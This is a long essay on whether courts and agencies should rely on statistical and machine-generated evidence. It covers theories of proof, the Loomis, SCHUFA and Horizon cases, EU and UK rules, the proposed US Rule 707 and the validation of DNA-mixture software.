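Enoch and colleagues begin with someone whose lottery ticket has a one-in-a-million chance of winning. Before he hears the result, he does not know that his ticket has lost. He does know once he reads the winning number in a newspaper, even if newspapers make enough mistakes to leave the same one-in-a-million chance that he has won. If he had won, the newspaper would probably have printed his number, but the odds of the lottery would have been the same. Enoch and colleagues call a belief sensitive if the person would most probably not have held it had it been false.

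A finding that relies on the witness is sensitive in this sense. If the bus had been red, she would probably not have called it blue, but the Blue Bus Company would still have owned 70 per cent of the buses. Similarly, if Jones had refused to join the attack, he would still have been standing in the yard.

The test distinguishes between machine verdicts that have the same score. Suppose a program gives two benefit claimants, Anna and Ben, a 95 per cent probability of fraud, which is odds of 19 to 1. Anna's occupation and address suggest odds of only 1 to 4, but undeclared wage payments into her account are 76 times as likely if she is committing fraud. Ben's odds come entirely from his occupation and address. If Anna were honest, the payments would probably be missing and her score would be about 20 per cent, whereas Ben's score would still be 95 per cent if he were honest. Hardly any real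 group has a fraud rate as high as Ben's, but many real scores combine evidence about a person's group with evidence about their own conduct, and the percentage does not show how much each contributes.

An official can partly run this test on a program by deleting the payments from Anna's file and seeing whether her score falls, which he could never do with a witness's memory. But this shows only how the program responds to data. He still has to judge what Anna's file would have contained if she had been honest.

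Smith objects that courts cannot use sensitivity as a standard of proof, because whether evidence is sensitive depends on the facts the court is trying to discover. If the witness has a grudge and would have blamed the Blue Bus Company whatever she saw, her evidence is not sensitive, but a court with no reason to doubt her may properly rely on it. Conversely, suppose that Joe is one of 100 people who carry televisions out of a shop during a riot, and only one of them paid. If Joe stole his on impulse, he would otherwise have gone home without one, and there would have been no evidence against him. The evidence is therefore sensitive, but convicting him on it still seems wrong.

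The legal scholar Michael Pardo prefers a different condition, called safety, which requires, roughly, that a belief could not easily have been false. Enoch and Spectre (2019), in *Sensitivity, safety, and the law*, reply that their account can handle the counterexamples. Smith's objection is somewhat weaker for machines. A court may be unable to tell whether one face match is sensitive, but testers can run the program on photographs of different people and count how often it wrongly reports a match.

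Enoch and colleagues do not think courts should value sensitivity for its own sake. They ask readers to choose a criminal justice system for their children. One convicts only on evidence that philosophers would approve, and the other is less respectable but less likely to convict an innocent person. They think choosing the first would be fetishism. They distrust statistics for a practical reason, which they adapt from the legal scholar Chris Sanchirico's argument about evidence of bad character.

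Suppose John is deciding whether to buy a £30 ticket or sneak in, and the fine for gatecrashing is £200. If a camera identifies 70 per cent of gatecrashers and wrongly identifies 1 per cent of ticket holders, he can expect to lose £140 by sneaking in and £32 by paying. If the court instead convicts everyone in the stadium because 99 per cent did not pay, he loses £200 by sneaking in and £230 by paying, so he has a financial reason to sneak in. Similarly, an agency that stopped Ben's payments because of his occupation and address would give Ben no financial reason to be honest.

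Chiao doubts that this effect is always large. Its size depends on whether people know how courts treat evidence and expect to end up in court, and many people obey the law for moral reasons anyway. Ben may not know what information the program uses, in which case it cannot change his behaviour. But an agency could rely on his ignorance only by keeping its criteria secret, which makes its decisions harder to contest.

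### Errors that call for an explanation

Smith suggests that courts should instead find against someone only if the evidence as a whole gives the claim against them normic support, meaning that the claim's being false would need more explanation than its being true. If ticket number 72 wins a lottery of 100 tickets, no explanation is needed. But if a witness says that a bus was blue and it was red, there must be some explanation, such as a lie, a hallucination or a misleading logo. On Smith's view, courts can demand a high probability as well. A court can assess normic support without already knowing whether the defendant is guilty, which it can't do with sensitivity.

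On this view, attaching a number to evidence does not weaken it. In a 1980 Michigan case, a court held the rental company Hertz liable for damage caused by a yellow truck with a Hertz logo, on evidence that Hertz owned 90 per cent of such trucks. Smith thinks the logo gave normic support, and that knowing how often such logos mislead did not remove it. By the same reasoning, attaching a percentage to a machine's verdict does not make the verdict merely statistical.

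Ben's score still fails the test, since he could be one of the five honest people in every hundred like him. Anna's payments probably pass, because an honest claimant who received them would have something to explain. Verdicts from programs whose workings nobody can follow are harder to classify. If a language model, given a case file, wrongly returns a guilty verdict, the mistake has some cause in its calculations, but its developers may dismiss it as one of the errors they expected. It is unclear whether such a mistake "calls for" an explanation, which supports Enoch and colleagues' complaint that this notion is obscure. A court could avoid the difficulty by relying on the evidence the model identifies instead of the model's confidence. If the model flags a phone record as contradicting an alibi, the court can examine the record itself.

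Smith admits that he gives no reason why the law should care about normic support. Gardiner, whom Chiao quotes, suggests that a court wrongs an innocent person if it convicts him and can only tell him "you win some you lose some". Chiao replies that an innocent person who spends years in prison is no better off if an eyewitness put him there. He seems right about the harm to the prisoner. But a mistake that needs explaining gives somebody a reason to look for the fault, whereas an institution that expects a certain number of errors may never investigate them.

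### Possibilities that nobody has ruled out

The philosopher Sarah Moss holds that proof beyond reasonable doubt requires knowledge of guilt. According to a review on the legal scholarship site Jotwell, she draws on David Lewis's idea that knowing something means being able to rule out the relevant possibilities in which it is false. One such possibility is that Jones was the prisoner who refused, and the 99 per cent figure does nothing to rule it out. A guard who saw Jones throw a punch can rule it out, even though guards sometimes make mistakes. Gardiner's *The Reasonable and the Relevant* uses the same idea to describe standards of proof without numbers. On that account, evidence can address particular ways a claim might be false as well as make the claim more probable.

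In Anna's case, the relevant possibilities might be that a clerk entered another woman's wages under her name, or that the payments came from her brother, who was repaying a loan. Raising the program's confidence from 95 to 99.9 per cent would not specifically address either one. An official who checks the payee's date of birth and asks the employer may change the probability by only a percentage point or two, but he rules out two ways the verdict could be wrong. Identifying these possibilities is more useful to an agency than raising the threshold, because officials then know what to check before they act.

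It is hard to say which possibilities are relevant. If all of them were, no court could convict anyone. Moss relies on a moral "rule of consideration", under which people should consider whether someone is an exception to a sound generalisation. Smartt (2020), in *Reconsidering the rule of consideration*, argues that Moss's account of legal proof crucially depends on this rule and should be rejected. Chiao adds that it is unclear whether the generalisation in the bus case is about a person (the driver) or just about a bus. The rule may well be a good one, but it is close to the intuition that the theory was supposed to explain. Gardiner's *Legal evidence and knowledge* sets out the case for a knowledge requirement and then casts doubt on it.

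### What it costs to refuse

Chiao thinks much of the unease about algorithms in court comes from the idea that showing something is true of many people just like you is different from showing that it is true of you. That objection would remain even if a program were fair, transparent and easy to understand. He contrasts it with the idea that greater accuracy always counts in favour of a method, even when other values outweigh it, and concludes that the unease is too hard to defend to justify rejecting algorithms outright.

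Part of his argument is that courts should ask how well a method tracks the truth over many cases. Suppose the police suspect everyone in a town of 9,900 people as well as the hundred prisoners. The rule "accuse whoever was in the yard" catches all 99 attackers and wrongly accuses only one of 9,901 innocent people. But if everybody knows that the attackers were in the yard, the rule wrongly accuses the only innocent person left. Chiao accepts that a method earns no credit for excluding people whom nobody suspected, so the argument is of little help in Jones's case. The example also shows how a developer could make a program's false-positive rate look tiny by testing it on people who were never plausible suspects.

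The more direct defence is legal probabilism, the thesis that standards of proof are best understood as probabilities. In *Legal Probabilism*, Hedden and Colyvan (2019) defend a qualified version against a range of objections. A probabilist can also explain some of the reluctance to act on a score alone. Suppose that investigators who look for corroboration find it in 90 per cent of real frauds and never find any against honest claimants. If they investigate a claimant with a 95 per cent score and find nothing, the probability of fraud falls to 66 per cent, because the failed search is as strong evidence against fraud as the alibi was against burglary. If they have not looked, 95 per cent may be correct, but the agency has skipped an easy way to find out more. This does not explain reluctance in the prison-yard case, where by assumption there is nothing more to find.

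Courts have also convicted people on little more than a DNA match from a database search, known as a cold hit. Smith cites cases from Tennessee, Ohio and California. His standard would block convictions that rest on the match alone, because an innocent person's profile could match by chance. Sensitivity supports such convictions, because the search would probably not have found the defendant if he had not committed the crime. Ross (2021), in *Justice in epistemic gaps*, notes that some theorists who reject bare statistics make an exception where the chance of error is minuscule. That exception concedes much to the probabilists, because it means that some probability is high enough. It would not obviously cover cold hits from face searches, where a false match is more likely.

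Refusing statistical evidence can also be unfair to victims. Suppose the Blue Bus Company runs 90 per cent of the buses in a town, and unidentified buses cause 1,000 accidents. A court that always holds the company liable will be wrong 100 times, while a court that never does will deny compensation to 900 people whom the company injured. Ross draws on litigation over drugs and industrial negligence to argue that leaving such people without a remedy can be a serious injustice. However, if the company always pays, its smaller rival never does and has less reason to drive carefully. In *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980), women who had been exposed before birth to a harmful drug could not tell which company had made it. California's Supreme Court made each manufacturer liable in proportion to its market share, unless the manufacturer could prove that it had not made the pills. A court could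 not divide a prison sentence for Jones in this way.

A ban on statistical evidence can protect institutions from challenges by the people they judge. Warren McCleskey, a black man on death row in Georgia, presented figures showing that killers of white victims were far more likely to receive the death penalty than killers of black victims. Chiao recounts that the US Supreme Court ruled against him five to four in 1987 because the figures did not show that any official had discriminated against him personally. A claimant might lose for the same reason if she could show only that a fraud program wrongly flags people like her twice as often as others.

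### Reasons, a hearing and an answerable person

A separate argument, which does not depend on what statistics can prove, is that a state owes a fair process as well as a correct result to anyone whose income or liberty it takes away. This duty applies even when the agency is usually right. In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), the US Supreme Court held that officials must offer a hearing before they end a person's welfare payments. Recipients must be able to answer the evidence and question the witnesses against them, and the person who decides must state the reasons and the evidence relied on.

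Giving reasons also improves accuracy. If Anna learns that the agency stopped her benefit because of certain payments, she can show that they came from her brother. But even if the agency's machine were so accurate that reasons were no longer needed for this purpose, without them Anna could not tell a lawful decision from an arbitrary one, and she would have nobody to hold to account for it.

Chiao considers a version of this argument based on the rule of law. Courts exist partly to check that the government has legal power over the person in front of them, and statistics show only that it usually has such power over similar people. He answers that courts must also treat like cases alike, which requires them to compare people. When sentencing Shonubi, a heroin courier, the trial court relied partly on the average amount that other Nigerian couriers had carried through the same airport. Chiao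 thinks this resembles ordinary sentencing, in which lawyers argue about which earlier cases are most similar. The comparison is weaker than he suggests, because precedents help a judge decide how severely to punish known conduct, whereas the average was used as evidence of how much Shonubi had carried.

Chiao also suggests that a very reliable speed camera could protect drivers from arbitrary fines as well as a judge could. This is plausible for a small fine if the driver can obtain the photograph and contest it. It is much less plausible for a prison sentence or a decision about a family's only income, where more depends on the facts of the individual case.

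In *Artificial Intelligence and the Dignity of the Judiciary* (2026), Tamez and Symons argue that the standing of judges is also at stake. They distinguish the worth every human being has, which no technology can reduce, from the dignity of an office, which depends on how its holder performs the role. Judges maintain the dignity of their office largely by giving reasons for their decisions. If they rely on an opaque program, they risk becoming overseers of its output, and the people they judge cannot understand or challenge the basis for the decision. A program also cannot replace a trusted colleague who presses a judge to reconsider.

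Juries are a difficulty for this view because they don't explain their verdicts. Tamez and Symons answer that juries follow a trustworthy procedure and that a human being is still responsible for the result. This is only partly convincing, since twelve people share the responsibility and normally none of them has to account for the verdict. A better answer may be that the defendant has heard the same evidence as the jury and has had a chance to reply to it. A machine's verdict could meet that condition if the defence could see what the machine used and test it.

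Tamez and Symons also consider the objection that fairer outcomes and fewer people in prison are worth lowering the status of judges. They reply that current tools offer few benefits that would justify this. That reply would fail if a tool delivered gains like those in the New York bail simulation, so it does not show that dignity outweighs accuracy. Tamez and Symons also worry that risk scores tie judges to retributive sentencing. That seems mistaken, because retribution punishes an offender for what he has done, while a risk score estimates what he may do. Their strongest argument concerns defendants, who lose the chance to challenge a decision if nobody can explain it. They would accept AI in court if it explained its output and a judge who understood its limits made the final decision.

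A language model's fluent reasons do not fulfill this duty by themselves. They protect Anna only if the official who signs the decision can defend them when she challenges them.

### Where the law has drawn the line

American courts faced the issue in *State v. Loomis* (2016). Prosecutors linked Eric Loomis to a drive-by shooting in Wisconsin. He denied involvement but pleaded guilty to fleeing a traffic officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. A COMPAS report rated him a high risk, and the judge cited this when sentencing him to six years in prison. Loomis argued that he could not check the score because its formula was secret, and that it described a group rather than him.

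The Wisconsin Supreme Court upheld his sentence but limited the use of such scores. A judge may not use one to decide whether to imprison an offender or for how long, or as the determinative factor in deciding whether the offender can be supervised safely in the community. The judge must also give other reasons that independently support the sentence. Reports containing scores must warn judges that the company keeps its method secret, that the scores identify high-risk groups and not particular high-risk individuals, and that studies have raised questions about racial disparities. The court accepted part of the objection to statistical evidence, but its main safeguard, the requirement to give other reasons, is weak because a judge influenced by a score can usually find such reasons afterwards.

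The European Union's data protection law, the GDPR, gives people a right not to be subject to decisions "based solely on automated processing" that have legal or similarly significant effects. There are exceptions for contracts that require such decisions, for explicit consent and for laws that contain safeguards. In case C-634/21 (2023), the EU Court of Justice considered whether SCHUFA, a German credit agency, was itself making such decisions when it produced scores that lenders used to decide on loans. The court ruled that producing the score is already an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The German court that referred the case had found that a poor score led to refusal in almost all cases. If only the lender's refusal counted as the decision, the lender could not explain the score to the applicant, because it did not know how SCHUFA had calculated it, and SCHUFA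 would not have to.

The ruling depends on how much a score influences decisions in practice, regardless of how accurate or confident it is. It concerned private contracts, but the same reasoning could apply to a benefit agency whose caseworkers sign nearly every finding that a fraud program produces.

In case C-203/22 (2025), the EU Court of Justice ruled on what a company must tell a person about an automated decision. An Austrian mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract costing ten euros a month because an automated check by Dun & Bradstreet Austria had rated the customer's finances as inadequate. The court held that the customer was entitled to a clear explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to their personal data. A complex formula or a description of every step would not be enough. The court suggested that a company could explain how far different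 data would have changed the result. If the company claims that this would reveal trade secrets, it must show the information to a regulator or court, which then weighs the competing interests.

This resembles the question behind sensitivity, but it concerns the person's data rather than their conduct. Ben could learn that his score would have been far lower if he had lived elsewhere, and he would then have strong grounds for complaint.

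The EU adopted its AI Act in 2024. Since February 2025, the Act has banned AI systems that use only profiling or personality traits to predict whether someone will commit a crime. It still allows systems that support a human assessment of someone's involvement in a crime, if that assessment already rests on objective facts directly linked to the crime. This distinction is close to the one between Anna's kind of evidence and Ben's.

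The Act also requires human oversight of "high-risk" systems, which include many that public authorities use to grant or withdraw benefits and many that help judges establish facts and apply the law. Developers must design these systems so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, stay alert to automation bias, and disregard or reverse their output. If a system identifies people remotely from their faces or other bodily features, at least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. The law may exempt police, border and asylum authorities from this check if it would be disproportionate.

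The oversight duty was due to apply to these systems from August 2026, but an amending law that entered into force in July 2026 postponed it. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), the duty will apply from 2 December 2027 to high-risk uses such as benefits and courts, and from 2 August 2028 to high-risk AI built into regulated products. No level of accuracy or confidence exempts a high-risk system from the duty, but it will protect people only if the overseers notice when the system is wrong. Researchers have tested in experiments whether they do.

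## The case for outside proof of reliability instead of the machine's own word

An official has to know which source is more accurate before he can follow it, and how often such verdicts are wrong before he can weigh one. Defenders of the fourth position argue that a machine cannot supply this knowledge about itself, so they rely on validation, meaning outside tests on cases with known answers.

### Reading the gauge to test the gauge

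The philosopher Jonathan Vogel imagined a driver, Roxanne, who trusts her petrol gauge without ever having checked it. Whenever it reads "full", she believes that the tank is full and records that the gauge was right. After a month her list has many successes and no failures, so she concludes that the gauge is reliable. Philosophers call this bootstrapping. Vogel used the example in 2000 against the theory that a belief counts as knowledge if a reliable process produced it. If the gauge happens to be reliable, the theory seems to imply that Roxanne knows every item on her list, and therefore knows that the gauge is reliable, although her method could not have led her to any other conclusion.

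Her check is certain to succeed whether the gauge is accurate or its needle has stuck at "full". The likelihood ratio is therefore 1, and the check gives her no evidence either way, however often she repeats it. Suppose she uses a dipstick instead. A gauge that is right 95 per cent of the time has an 86 per cent probability of matching the dipstick three times out of three. If the needle is stuck at "full" and the tank is full on a fifth of the occasions, that probability is 0.8 per cent. Three matches are therefore more than 100 times as likely with the accurate gauge as with the stuck one.

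A court that accepts a program's verdict because the program reports 99 per cent confidence repeats the mistake of Roxanne, who judged her fuel gauge reliable from its own readings. So does a judge who asks a language model whether its answer is correct and accepts a yes. A machine's own outputs can reveal a fault. If a model gives conflicting answers to the same question, at least one is wrong, and a gauge that still points to "full" after 400 miles without refuelling is broken. But passing such checks does not establish that a machine is accurate.

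An outside check can be useful even if nobody has proved it accurate. When two unproven instruments agree, each supports the other, provided they are unlikely to fail in the same way. Two fraud programs that learned from the same flawed files do not meet this condition.

The argument also allows the use of confidence scores if outside tests show that they are calibrated. Whether the confidence of present language models passes such tests is a separate, empirical question.

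### Witnesses that nobody can cross-examine

Courts have long dealt with sources that assert their own reliability, because every witness does. The legal scholar Andrea Roth compares machines to witnesses in *Machine Testimony* (2017). A human witness may lie, speak ambiguously, forget or misperceive, so courts rely on the oath, the chance to watch the witness and, above all, cross-examination by the other side. Roth argues that machines have comparable failings. A designer can build one to mislead, a program can learn to give false answers, its output can be ambiguous, and errors in its code or inputs can corrupt its analysis. A jury that relies on a machine's assertion faces these dangers with no witness to question about them.

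Roth thinks that no single rule fits all machines. She proposes that opponents get access to the program before trial, that they see its earlier and inconsistent outputs, and that courts sometimes hear from the people who built it. Machines are easier to test than human witnesses. A defence expert with access to a face-matching program can run it on a thousand blurred photographs and count its mistakes, but nobody can repeat an eyewitness's sighting in different light.

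### Section 69 and the presumption that computers work

English law has had two different rules on who must prove that a computer works. Section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984 put the burden on the party relying on the computer. According to the Ministry of Justice's *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025), that party had to show that there were no reasonable grounds to think a document produced by the computer was inaccurate because of improper use. The party also had to show that the computer had been operating properly, or that any fault had not affected the document.

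The test was easier to pass than it sounds. In *R v Shephard* (1993), the House of Lords accepted a store detective's evidence that the shop's tills had been working. She knew how staff used the tills but was not an expert in their software.

The Law Commission, which reviews the law of England and Wales, recommended in 1997 that Parliament repeal section 69 without replacing it. It thought the section served little purpose, partly because most computer errors were either obvious or came from data entered incorrectly. Parliament repealed it in 1999. Since 2000 the courts have presumed that a computer was operating correctly unless someone produces evidence that it may not have been. If someone does, the party relying on the computer has to prove that it worked.

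Judges have presumed that everyday instruments such as watches and speedometers work. But anyone with a second watch can catch a faulty one, whereas an accounting program that fails in a few branches under rare conditions looks normal everywhere else. Even a very low error rate does not justify presuming in a criminal trial that such a program works. If 12,000 branches balance their accounts every week and the software creates a false shortfall once in every 10,000 accounts, it produces about 62 false shortfalls a year. If real thefts are about as common, about half of the shortfalls are false.

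### The Horizon prosecutions

The Post Office began installing Horizon, an accounting system supplied by Fujitsu, across its branches in 1999. When Horizon showed a shortfall, the Post Office held the sub-postmaster who ran the branch responsible, and it brought most of the prosecutions itself. Courts convicted hundreds of people of theft, fraud and false accounting. Seema Misra's defence sought data that would have let its expert test the system, but the Post Office did not provide all of it. A jury convicted her in 2010, and the judge sent her to prison while she was pregnant.

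The first thorough outside examination of Horizon in court came in a civil case that some 550 sub-postmasters brought against the Post Office. In December 2019 Mr Justice Fraser, who had access to Fujitsu's own records of known errors, found that bugs had caused shortfalls in branch accounts, that the first version of the system was "not remotely robust", and that Fujitsu staff could alter a branch's accounts remotely. The Post Office spent more than £100 million trying to stop the sub-postmasters from proving this, according to Computer Weekly's *Former Post Office legal boss referred to disciplinary council*.

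In 2021 the Court of Appeal quashed 39 convictions, including Misra's. The Post Office (Horizon System) Offences Act 2024 then quashed the remaining convictions that met certain conditions, without individual appeals. Ministers accepted that this would clear some guilty people. The Act did not change the rule of evidence.

How far the presumption caused the convictions is disputed. DIGIT reported the government's view that they resulted from deliberate failures to interrogate and disclose evidence, and that no change to the presumption could protect a court from a party that misleads it. This is partly right, because under section 69 the Post Office could have called a Fujitsu witness to say that Horizon worked, and at some trials it did. But the presumption relieved the Post Office of having to look for proof and put the burden of finding a fault on people who could not see the records.

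Courts were also unreceptive when someone did allege a fault. Lord Beamish, a long-standing campaigner for the sub-postmasters, told the House of Lords about June Tooby, who used an earlier Post Office program called Capture. He said she defended herself and explained to the judge why she thought the computer was wrong, but the judge dismissed the idea out of hand.

### What the government has done since

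In January 2025 the Ministry of Justice asked for evidence on whether the presumption was still fit for purpose. It proposed that any reform cover evidence that software generates, such as Horizon's accounts or the output of fraud detectors, but not material that a device merely records, such as text messages and photographs. It also proposed excluding breathalyser readouts, although a breathalyser calculates its result.

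The call for evidence closed in April 2025. In February 2026 peers tried to bring back section 69 through the Victims and Courts Bill, but they withdrew the amendment after the justice minister, Baroness Levitt, asked them to leave the matter with her (Parallel Parliament, *Victims and Courts Bill Debate*, 2026). In March they tried a narrower version, which would have abolished the presumption but let computer evidence in if nobody challenged it, if nobody reasonably could, or if the court was satisfied that it was reliable. They withdrew that too, after Lord Arbuthnot said he had the impression that the minister preferred to act through the Criminal Procedure Rules, which govern how criminal courts handle cases. Parallel Parliament also records his summary of a letter from her, according to which French courts require proof that digital evidence is reliable and unaltered, and German courts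 require systems to meet formal test protocols.

The Criminal Procedure Rule Committee's *1 May 2026 minutes* (2026) show that members approved draft amendments on "hearsay and direct evidence from the same computer system", for ministers to discuss with the peers who had spoken in the debate. Members also discussed the "potentially severe consequences" of requiring proof in every case that a computer worked. The committee's next rules, *The Criminal Procedure (Amendment) (No. 2) Rules 2026*, were made in June and are mostly in force from 5 October. They leave the parts on expert evidence and hearsay unchanged.

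The draft's title refers to a distinction in the Criminal Justice Act 2003. Hearsay is a statement made outside court that a party offers as proof of what it asserts. If a computer's output depends on information that a person typed in, the Act requires proof that the information was accurate. But it expressly preserves the presumption that a mechanical device was properly set. A rule that made prosecutors separate output that depends on typed information from output that doesn't would help a defendant whose clerk had mistyped a figure more than it would help a sub-postmaster who had typed everything correctly into a program that miscalculated the balance.

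Lord Arbuthnot told the House that the government's approach leaves in place "the absurdity that computer evidence is held to be reliable". According to Parallel Parliament, he also asked whether civil courts would follow, and Baroness Kidron asked how anyone could contest a fault without access to the system.

### An expert behind the machine

In American federal courts, Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence requires a party that calls an expert to show that the expert's evidence will more likely than not help the court, rest on sufficient data, and come from reliable methods reliably applied. The rule covers a DNA analyst who relies on software, but it does not clearly cover a police officer who enters a photograph into a program and reports the match.

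The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2025) proposed to close this gap with a new Rule 707, which would apply the same standards to "machine-generated evidence" offered without an expert, except the output of "simple scientific instruments". Many commenters thought this too broad, including the trial lawyers' organisation AAJ (2026), which doubted that the exception would narrow it effectively. In testimony recorded in the Committee's *Evidence Rules Hearing* (2026), Thomas Allman considered the rule premature because parties might not routinely offer such evidence without an expert. He preferred a separate rule that presumed unreliable black-box evidence inadmissible. The American Civil Liberties Union and the New York City Bar Association replied that parties were already offering machine-generated evidence without an expert, especially in criminal cases.

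In May 2026 the committee redrafted the rule to cover only artificial intelligence and to require notice to the other side, according to its chair, Judge Furman, in *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules* (2026). The party offering the evidence would ordinarily have to call an expert to explain how the system reliably produced it. In "exceptional circumstances" a court could accept other proof, such as convincing validation tests and objective studies showing a low error rate. The committee did not send the redraft out for comment. It decided to consult technology experts and lawyers first, at its autumn 2026 meeting.

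The draft's explanatory note says judges should ask whether the training data represent the population in the case, whether testers validated the system in similar circumstances, and whether people independent of the developer have evaluated it. If nobody can explain how a system reaches its results, the court should usually exclude them. But the court can admit them if an expert describes how developers trained the system and shows through validation that it rarely errs.

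With such a system, the expert can add little to the validation studies, so it is reasonable to ask why the rule requires her. She is mainly there to say whether the studies apply to the case, for example whether anyone tested the program on photographs as blurred as this one, and to answer questions about it.

Some commenters thought that a requirement to call an expert would become outdated because future AI might be "self-validating". If the term means that a system reports its own reliability, such a system has the same problem as Roxanne's gauge. The term could also mean that other people can easily check the system's answers, which is already possible with some machines for some questions.

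The redraft defines AI as a system that makes "predictions, recommendations or decisions", which may leave out an accounting program like Horizon. In addition, the Federal Rules of Evidence mostly do not apply at sentencing, in bail hearings or to applications for arrest warrants, so even a strict Rule 707 would not have affected a risk score like the one in Eric Loomis's case, or a face match that police use only to obtain a warrant.

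### AI statements as hearsay

The evidence scholar Jeffrey Bellin has proposed treating AI statements as hearsay. American rules define hearsay as a person's statement, so they do not cover a machine's output, even when it resembles testimony. If courts extended the definition, they would exclude such output unless an exception applied. Lord Arbuthnot similarly told peers that, in English law, evidence derived from a computer is hearsay, according to Parallel Parliament's *All 1 Lord Arbuthnot of Edrom contributions* (2026).

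Treating AI output as hearsay is appealing because nobody has to understand the program to apply the rule. But courts exclude hearsay mainly so that the speaker will come and answer questions, which a program can't do. For this reason, Furman concludes that the hearsay rule probably does not fit AI. Excluding all AI output would also treat a thoroughly tested program like an untested one.

In *People v. Wakefield* (2022), the defendant argued that he had a right to confront the source code of the DNA program that incriminated him. New York's highest court disagreed. The program's creator had testified and answered questions.

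Draft rules for civil courts in Ontario would require a party that relies on AI-generated evidence to show that it is valid and reliable. In scientific usage these are different properties. A bathroom scale that always shows three kilos too much is reliable, because it gives the same result every time, but it isn't valid. Running a language model twenty times tests only its reliability.

### Two programs and one DNA sample

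DNA-mixture software best illustrates what outside proof involves, because laboratories can test it on samples whose contributors they know. A DNA profile is a set of peaks on a chart, each representing a genetic variant. If three people have touched a door handle, their peaks overlap, those of a person who left little DNA may be missing, and laboratory processing adds false ones. Programs such as STRmix and TrueAllele try many combinations of possible contributors and amounts of DNA, score how well each would reproduce the peaks, and use these scores to calculate a likelihood ratio for the suspect.

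A DNA-analysis program's result depends on modelling choices, such as how small a peak must be to count as noise. In *People v. Hillary* (2016), New York prosecutors accused Oral Hillary of killing a twelve-year-old boy. TrueAllele's analysis of DNA from under the boy's fingernail was inconclusive. Prosecutors then obtained a STRmix analysis linking Hillary to the sample. The judge excluded the STRmix result because the state police laboratory that produced the data had not validated STRmix for its own work. He later acquitted Hillary, though the acquittal does not show which program was closer to the truth.

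In a later federal case, two DNA analysis programs contradicted each other more starkly. William Thompson reported in 2023 that STRmix had found the evidence 24 times as probable if the suspect had not contributed, while TrueAllele had found it at least 1.2 million times as probable if he had. An official who saw only one of these figures would not have known that the programs disagreed.

Testers can check likelihood ratios without knowing whether anyone is guilty. By definition, a ratio of 1,000 or more comes up at least 1,000 times as often for true contributors as for non-contributors. Since it can't come up more than 100 per cent of the time for contributors, it should come up at most once in 1,000 times for non-contributors. A laboratory can compare its DNA mixtures with the profiles of thousands of known non-contributors and count how often high ratios appear. If a ratio above 1,000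 appears five times in every 1,000 comparisons, the program overstates the evidence.

In *United States v. Gissantaner* (2021), a federal appeals court relied on a test of this type. STRmix had correctly excluded 99.1 per cent of about 300,000 people known not to be in the mixture, and most of the false inclusions had low likelihood ratios. The court admitted a ratio of 49 million. The test is good evidence that the program seldom incriminates the wrong person, but 300,000 comparisons are too few to confirm a ratio that someone not in the mixture should get less than once in 49 million times.

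Presidential science advisers concluded in 2016 that studies had established the method's validity only for mixtures of up to three people in which the person of interest supplied at least a fifth of the DNA. Gissantaner's supposed share was 7 per cent. Standards published since then require each laboratory to test the program on known mixtures that cover the range of its casework, including the number of contributors and the smallest amounts of DNA. In a 2021 draft review, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology found too little public data for outsiders to judge how reliable the method is in practice.

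### Verdicts without an answer key

A laboratory knows who contributed to a DNA mixture it made, but nobody has comparable knowledge about guilt. Courts seldom discover their errors, and exonerations are an unrepresentative sample because they cluster in cases where DNA survived or someone kept investigating. Samuel Gross and colleagues estimated in 2014 that at least 4 per cent of people sentenced to death in the United States are innocent, and most of them will never be identified.

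Developers can test a program against past verdicts, but this measures how often it agrees with courts. Suppose courts are right in 90 per cent of cases. A program that is right in 98 per cent, and whose errors are independent of theirs, would agree with them in only about 88 per cent, while a program that copied every judicial mistake would agree in 100 per cent and appear perfect. A score calibrated on convictions predicts guilt only to the extent that the convictions were correct.

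The partial substitutes for a reliable set of correct answers all have limits. An agency can investigate a random sample of claims thoroughly, which gives more accurate answers than routine decisions do, although investigators also err. Researchers can stage thefts and test a program on the resulting files, but volunteers who steal a purse on instruction may leave different traces from real thieves. Testers can validate parts of a verdict separately, such as the face match or the transcription of an interview. But if a finding depends on five such steps, and each is right 95 per cent of the time independently of the others, all five are right only 77 per cent of the time. Nobody can use this method to test the final step, in which the program weighs everything together.

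The number of test cases needed is another obstacle. If a program makes no mistakes in *n* test cases, statisticians can be 95 per cent sure that its error rate is below about 3 divided by *n*. Showing that the error rate is below 1 per cent therefore takes about 300 flawless cases, and showing that it is below one in 1,000 takes about 3,000. A language model that decides varied legal disputes would need a separate set of test cases for each kind of dispute.

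Nobody has measured how reliably judges determine guilt either, so defenders of machines can fairly reject the claim that judges are known to be more accurate. But this does not supply the missing evidence that the machines are reliable, and a judge's reasons can at least be challenged on appeal. With present methods, institutions can demand outside proof of reliability for a DNA ratio or a face match, but nobody can provide it for a bare verdict of "guilty".

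### Answers that carry their own proof

Some outputs can be checked directly, so their source needs no track record. In 1903 Frank Cole showed that 2^67 − 1 is not prime by multiplying its factors, 193,707,721 and 761,838,257,287. Anyone can repeat the multiplication, so it does not matter how Cole found the factors or how sure he was.

Computer scientists use the term certificate for something that accompanies an answer and lets others check it. The most general kind is a formal proof, which sets out every step of an argument in a language so strict that a small program can check it. A mathematician who receives a formal proof from an AI system can accept it if it passes the checker and should reject it if it fails, whatever the system's record. She still has to trust the checker, but it is much smaller than the AI system, and other people can write their own. She also has to make sure that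 the formal statement expresses what she meant, because the checker can't verify that.

Parts of legal work allow something similar. A program that calculates a housing benefit can list each rule and figure it used, and a caseworker can redo the sum. A judge can look up a cited precedent. A record of every transaction would have let a sub-postmaster recalculate the balance that Horizon showed. But a certificate covers only what follows from the inputs. A claimant's intent to deceive does not follow from her bank records the way a product follows from its factors, so a finding of fraud cannot be certified this way.

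### Cost, unequal resources, secrecy and updates

Successive British governments have defended the presumption mainly on practical grounds. Parallel Parliament's *All 1 Baroness Kidron contributions to the Victims and Courts Bill 2024-26* (2026) records two ministers, from different parties, warning that almost every prosecution now uses computer evidence and that a change would cause delays. Baroness Kidron argued the opposite, that evidence this common should not be above the law. The ministers' objection is strong against section 69, which would now apply to every text message. It is weaker against the March 2026 amendment, which required proof only when someone had reasonable grounds for a challenge.

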